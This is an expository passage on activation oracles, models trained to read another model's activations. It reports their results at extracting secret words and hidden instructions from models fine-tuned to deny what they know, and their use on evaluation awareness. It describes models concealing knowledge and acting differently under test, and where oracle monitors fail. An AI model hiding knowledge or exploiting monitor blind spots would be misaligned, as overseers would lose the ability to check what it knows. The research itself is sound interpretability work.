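Researchers use a probe to answer one question that they choose in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer any ordinary-language question about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Researchers run the original model on a prompt, record its activations and insert them into an early layer of the oracle, alongside a question such as "What is the secret word?"

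To insert an activation *v*, they add it to the oracle's own activation *h* after rescaling it to the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖*v*/‖*v*‖

If *h* is (10, 0) and *v* is (3, 4), their lengths are 10 and 5. The method doubles *v* to (6, 8) and adds it to *h*, which gives (16, 8). The oracle then processes the result with its remaining layers and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models whose activations hadn't appeared in training.

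In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained several of these models to use information while denying that they had it. One group of models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Another model follows coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59 per cent on it, compared with 52 per cent.

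Methods that used only the models' text were also effective. The best one Cywiński and colleagues tested was to write the start of a user message, such as "The secret is", and have the model complete it. Oracles matched or beat the best text-based methods on two of the three kinds of secret. With a fourth task on harmful fine-tuning included, they matched or beat the best earlier method of any type on three of the four tasks.

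An activation oracle closely resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described. It takes a model's internal states as input, is trained on questions whose answers people already know, and must then answer other questions. It could also fail in a similar way, by reconstructing the model's prompt from the activations and answering as a reader of that prompt would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. The tests with secret words are valuable because the prompt doesn't contain the word, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't reveal it. However, the oracle failed to name the word about four times out of five. Even when it succeeds, recovering a word like "moon" doesn't show what the model believes about it.

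The oracles' answers can be hard to use. Bauer and colleagues report that oracles make things up and give vague answers, and that their improved training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is, and cites tests in which about half the written answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) concerns fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle's failure to mention one of those concepts is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

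Researchers have also begun to ask oracles about beliefs directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It presents the options in both orders and averages the results, in case the oracle favours whichever option comes last. But the training tasks Karvonen and colleagues describe didn't include labels for what a model believed, so an oracle could answer "evaluation" because the activations show that the prompt looks like a test, whether or not the model has concluded that it is one. A better test would change the activations that lead the oracle to say "evaluation" and check whether the model then behaves as it does in deployment.
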